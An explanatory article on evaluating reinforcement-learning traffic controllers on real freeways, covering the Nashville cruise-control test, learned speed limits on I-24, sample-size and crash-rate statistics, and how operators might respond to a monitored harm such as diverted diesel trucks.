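The researchers compared candidate controllers on fuel economy, throughput and speed in three simulated traffic conditions. On a free-flowing road, one candidate used a quarter less fuel per mile but slowed traffic from 72 to 52 mph. Judged on fuel economy alone, it would have looked excellent. They used it only below 60 mph and switched to another controller above that.

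On the road, the cruise control kept its standard safety functions. Extra software held the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

For the evaluation, the researchers used 276 roadside cameras, independent of the cars' own sensors, along 4.2 miles of the freeway. They grouped vehicles by distance behind the nearest controlled car. Speeds varied less and estimated fuel consumption was lower among vehicles closer behind a controlled car. On the Friday, the joint spread of speed and acceleration among slower vehicles was 29% smaller within 300 metres of a controlled car than at 300 to 600 metres.

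These results suggest that the cars smoothed the traffic but don't establish how much fuel the test saved. Jang and colleagues say they can't know what would have happened without the controlled cars. Most of the cars used ordinary cruise control on the Monday, and bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on the Tuesday, so neither day is a clean baseline.

The comparison by distance is also a problem because vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly, and the fuel figures are rates at each instant, not totals per kilometre. A slower car can burn less fuel per second without using less on the whole trip. The fuel figures are calculated from speed and acceleration, with energy models from the same project that supplied the fuel term in the reward, so an error in those models could affect both the training and the evaluation. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models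 with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) also stresses that the project's energy results depend heavily on the models' accuracy.

The server that suggested speeds was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day of full deployment without a recorded fault, but the comparison of speeds and fuel by distance pools all three days. Operators should log when a controller is receiving its inputs, or they may judge a controller that was partly switched off.

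The field results cover speed, acceleration and estimated fuel use but not throughput, which is important to measure when fuel is in the reward. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) simulated a related controller that saved over 15% of fuel in traffic with many waves. The larger gaps between vehicles that absorbed the waves also reduced throughput, but by less when other drivers moved into them.

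More recently, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) estimated how much smoothing traffic could cut emissions in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*. They used nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same cameras. For each reconstructed trip, they computed a smoother one that took the same time and never fell more than 0.1 miles behind the original. On the smoother trips, passenger cars would have emitted 9.8% to 14.1% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane, and the potential reduction for trucks was about twice as large. The calculation uses the whole trip, including parts a real controller couldn't foresee, so it estimates the potential reduction, not the effect of the test.

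Ji and colleagues' overview of earlier research credits the Nashville field test with a 12–16% reduction. Jang and colleagues report gains of about 9% in simulation but give no percentage for their own field results.

### Learned speed limits on the same freeway

On March 8, 2024, a learned controller took over the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of I-24. Every 30 seconds, it chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph for each sign. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, give the reward for each sign as a weighted sum:

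r = w_a r_a + w_s r_s + w_m r_m

The adaptability term, r_a, penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term, r_s, encourages limits that step down gradually before a queue, and the mobility term, r_m, encourages high limits when traffic allows them. Crashes aren't in the reward, so they can serve as a check. Warning accuracy is a less independent check, because the adaptability term already tends to penalise a high limit in front of a queue, which is a missed warning.

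Several safeguards restrict the policy's control of the signs. The policy can't set a limit more than 10 mph above that of the next sign downstream, so drivers don't face a sudden drop. Other rules keep the limits close to actual traffic speeds, enforce local maximums, and lower any limit that is higher than those on both neighbouring signs. Each new version of the policy first runs for about a month on live data without controlling the signs.

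Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of the policy's choices reached the signs unchanged. This figure excludes signs with a lower local maximum and includes the quiet hours, when the right limit is usually obvious. In the eastbound rush hour, it was 86.5%. An operator who saw only the daily average would miss that the safeguards change the policy's choices most often during rush hour, when the controller has the most to do.

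A low override rate is also weak evidence that the controller helps. In an earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that observations from the road differed more from simulated ones than from one real day to another. They took the low override rate as a sign that the policy coped with this mismatch. But the safeguards check whether a speed limit is permissible, and a permissible limit can still fail to improve traffic.

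The warnings provide a better test. If a vehicle drops below 30 mph between two signs, the sign it has just passed should have shown 30. The 2025 evaluation measured how often this happened, and how often a sign showed 30 when traffic ahead stayed above 40:

| Controller | Its input | Judged with | Slow traffic correctly warned | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
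| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older, rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The controller misses 2% of the slow traffic when evaluated with the radar that also supplies its input, but 11.4% when evaluated with the cameras. Some of the difference may come from an approximation in the radar figures, but most of it probably comes from the radar's coarse averages, which hide short slowdowns from both the controller and its evaluators. The 94.0% in the last row warrants similar caution, because the cameras were used for both input and evaluation.

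The learned controller's advantage over the rule-based one is more convincing, because both used radar and both were evaluated with the cameras. The comparison covers 15 weekday mornings on about four miles of road, and the rule-based controller only calculated limits in the background.

The crash results are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs came into use with the year after. They separated crashes that happened while the nearest sign showed a lowered limit, or would have shown one, from the rest:

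| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| With a lowered limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Without a lowered limit | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Secondary crashes (caused by an earlier crash) | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The paper's summary reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate. This figure appears to be the sum of the 14% fall in crashes under a lowered limit and the 12% rise in other crashes, assuming that both would otherwise have risen at the same rate. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%.

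Even if the signs did reduce crashes, these figures don't show that the learned controller was responsible. The signs came into use in June 2023 with the rule-based controller, and the learned one ran for only the last three and a half months of the year. Crash records may also have become more complete, because some staff at the traffic centre began using unusual sign changes to find incidents they might once have missed. Zhang and colleagues call the crash results preliminary and say that a longer evaluation is under way.

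### How much data a conclusion needs

Chance alone could explain the fall in crashes with a lowered limit. The monthly figures correspond to about 221 crashes in the year before and 190 in the year after. If crashes occur independently, the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about √(221 + 190), or 20. The difference of 31 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations, and a difference at least that large would occur about 12% of the time even if the risk hadn't changed. Secondary crashes fell from 86 to 43, or by 3.8 standard deviations. Chance is very unlikely to explain that fall, though weather or roadworks could have contributed.

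Throughput is easier to study because every day gives a reading. The number of days needed in each condition, with and without the controller, is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation between days and d is the change to detect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of noticing a real change of size d, called the power, at 80%. If daily throughput varies by 8%, detecting a 5% change takes

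2 × 7.84 × (8 / 5)² = 40 days

in each condition. A 10% change takes only 10 days, but a 2% change takes 251.

A long baseline shortens the time needed to detect a change. With 250 weekdays of data from before the launch, 22 days with the controller are enough to detect a 5% change. In the Project Flow sketch, Caltrans retrains the controller every six weeks, so each version runs for about 30 weekdays. With only 30 baseline days, the smallest change the operators could reliably detect in that time would be 5.8%, and they would miss many real declines before the next version replaced the current one.

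These calculations assume that days are independent. If each day's throughput has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, about 74 days are needed instead of 40. Changes caused by seasons or roadworks can also be mistaken for effects of the controller. Operators who can switch the controller off without much disruption should do so on randomly chosen days to get the comparison that the Nashville test lacked. This works less well if drivers change their routes in response to the controller and keep using the new routes on days when it is off.

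Measuring rare harms takes far more data. A controller with a true collision rate of λ per kilometre has an e^(−100,000λ) chance of running for 100,000 vehicle-kilometres without a collision. That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3 per 100,000 km, so a collision-free run of this length gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 collisions per 100,000 km.

Driving 100,000 km without a crash is very weak assurance that a controller is safe. About 160,000 vehicles a day use the 17 miles of I-24, so 42 crashes a month is roughly 0.03 per 100,000 km, counting only crashes that caused a visible jam. A controller with no crashes in 100,000 km could still have a crash rate a hundred times higher. Bringing the upper bound on its crash rate down to the I-24 rate would take about 9.5 million km without a crash. On the 800 metres at CA-24, that is eight months of traffic at 2,000 vehicles an hour, day and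 night.

Operators can't wait that long, so they need leading indicators that warn them earlier, such as very short times to collision. If these happen once per 1,000 km, operators will see about 100 of them in 100,000 km, and comparing two periods of that length has an 80% chance of revealing a 40% increase. An indicator is useful only if it rises when crashes do, so operators should still record every crash and check that the two rise together as they collect more data.

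### What happened to the diesel trucks

Enough data doesn't guarantee a response. The invented changelog in Gilbert and colleagues' sketch shows how a decline can appear in the records for weeks before anyone acts on it:

| Date in 2021 | Entry |
|---|---|
| January 1 | The controller starts work on the real road |
| February 14 | Performance is below the simulation's forecast, so engineers lengthen the simulated road and retrain |
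| April 1 | Caltrans reports that the controller slows diesel vehicles, and adds diesel throughput and density to the oversight metrics |
| May 15 | Both diesel metrics have fallen significantly, but nobody changes anything |
| June 12 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and the cities call an emergency meeting |

Monitoring worked well in February, when the engineers saw that the real reward fell short of the simulation's forecast and looked for the reason. In April, it also detected the slowing of diesel vehicles before any resident had complained.

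The officials then left the reward and the simulation unchanged because accidents and driver complaints hadn't increased. But diverted trucks would harm residents rather than drivers. Many of the complaints concerned the area near Emeryville, a neighbouring city that took no part in the regular meetings. The trucks' new routes, noise and exhaust were all outside the 800 metres that the metrics covered.

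By May, officials should have asked where the trucks had gone. Fewer diesel vehicles were leaving by the exit and fewer were waiting there, so they must have been going somewhere else, unless freight traffic had dropped. The new metrics had no threshold and no assigned response, so officials could note a significant decline without investigating it. A rule written in April could have required a truck count on nearby streets within a week of any 10% fall.

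In June, Caltrans used the records to trace the complaints back to the controller. But the officials then set up a taskforce and gave it up to two more regular meetings to recommend a remedy. That could have taken until early September, five months after the first report, and the sketch doesn't say whether anyone switched the controller off in the meantime.

### Responding to a bad reading

Operators should first check the sensor, because this is quick and a false reading can lead them to damage a good policy. They can compare the reading with one from a second instrument and check whether it changed when the traffic did or when someone serviced the equipment. If the reading suggests immediate danger, they should stop the controller before checking the sensor.

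If the reading is real, the next step is usually to roll back to an earlier policy, which requires a saved version without the same fault. In the Project Flow story, every earlier version slowed diesel vehicles, so the operators would have had to switch the controller off. On I-24, the evaluators ran the older rule-based controller in the background, which takes little extra effort and keeps both a comparison and a possible replacement available.

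A rollback gives the engineers time to repair the policy. If the harm has a clear acceptable level, they can add a limit. For example, they could require that diesel vehicles take no longer to reach the exit, relative to cars, than they did before the launch. If the simulation is wrong, they should correct it, as in the sketch's proposal to retrain the controller with better-modelled diesel vehicles. The sketch's other proposal, a city ordinance against diesel traffic on residential streets, might relieve the residents, but it would leave the fault in place and put the burden on truck drivers.

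The engineers should usually try other fixes before changing the reward, because a new reward can alter the controller's behaviour everywhere, and a metric added to it is no longer an independent check. If they add diesel throughput, they will need another way to check whether trucks are well served, and they should name it in the same changelog entry. Truck counts on residential streets would be a good choice, along with door-to-door times from a few freight companies. They should start collecting the replacement data before they retrain, so that they have a baseline.

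Raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real problems. If six metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm at every review, and their errors are independent, 26% of reviews will raise at least one alarm when nothing is wrong. Splitting each metric by four vehicle types raises this to 71%, and people soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Requiring a deviation of three standard errors cuts the 71% to about 6%, but detecting a 5% change in throughput then takes 75 days in each condition instead of 40.

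Operators can reduce this conflict by using two thresholds, a low one that prompts a sensor check or a truck count, and a higher one that stops the controller. The higher one should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that switching off a good controller for a week delays drivers by a total of 500 hours, while leaving a faulty one on delays them by 5,000. Operators should then switch the controller off if the chance of a fault is more than 500 / 5,500, or about 9%.
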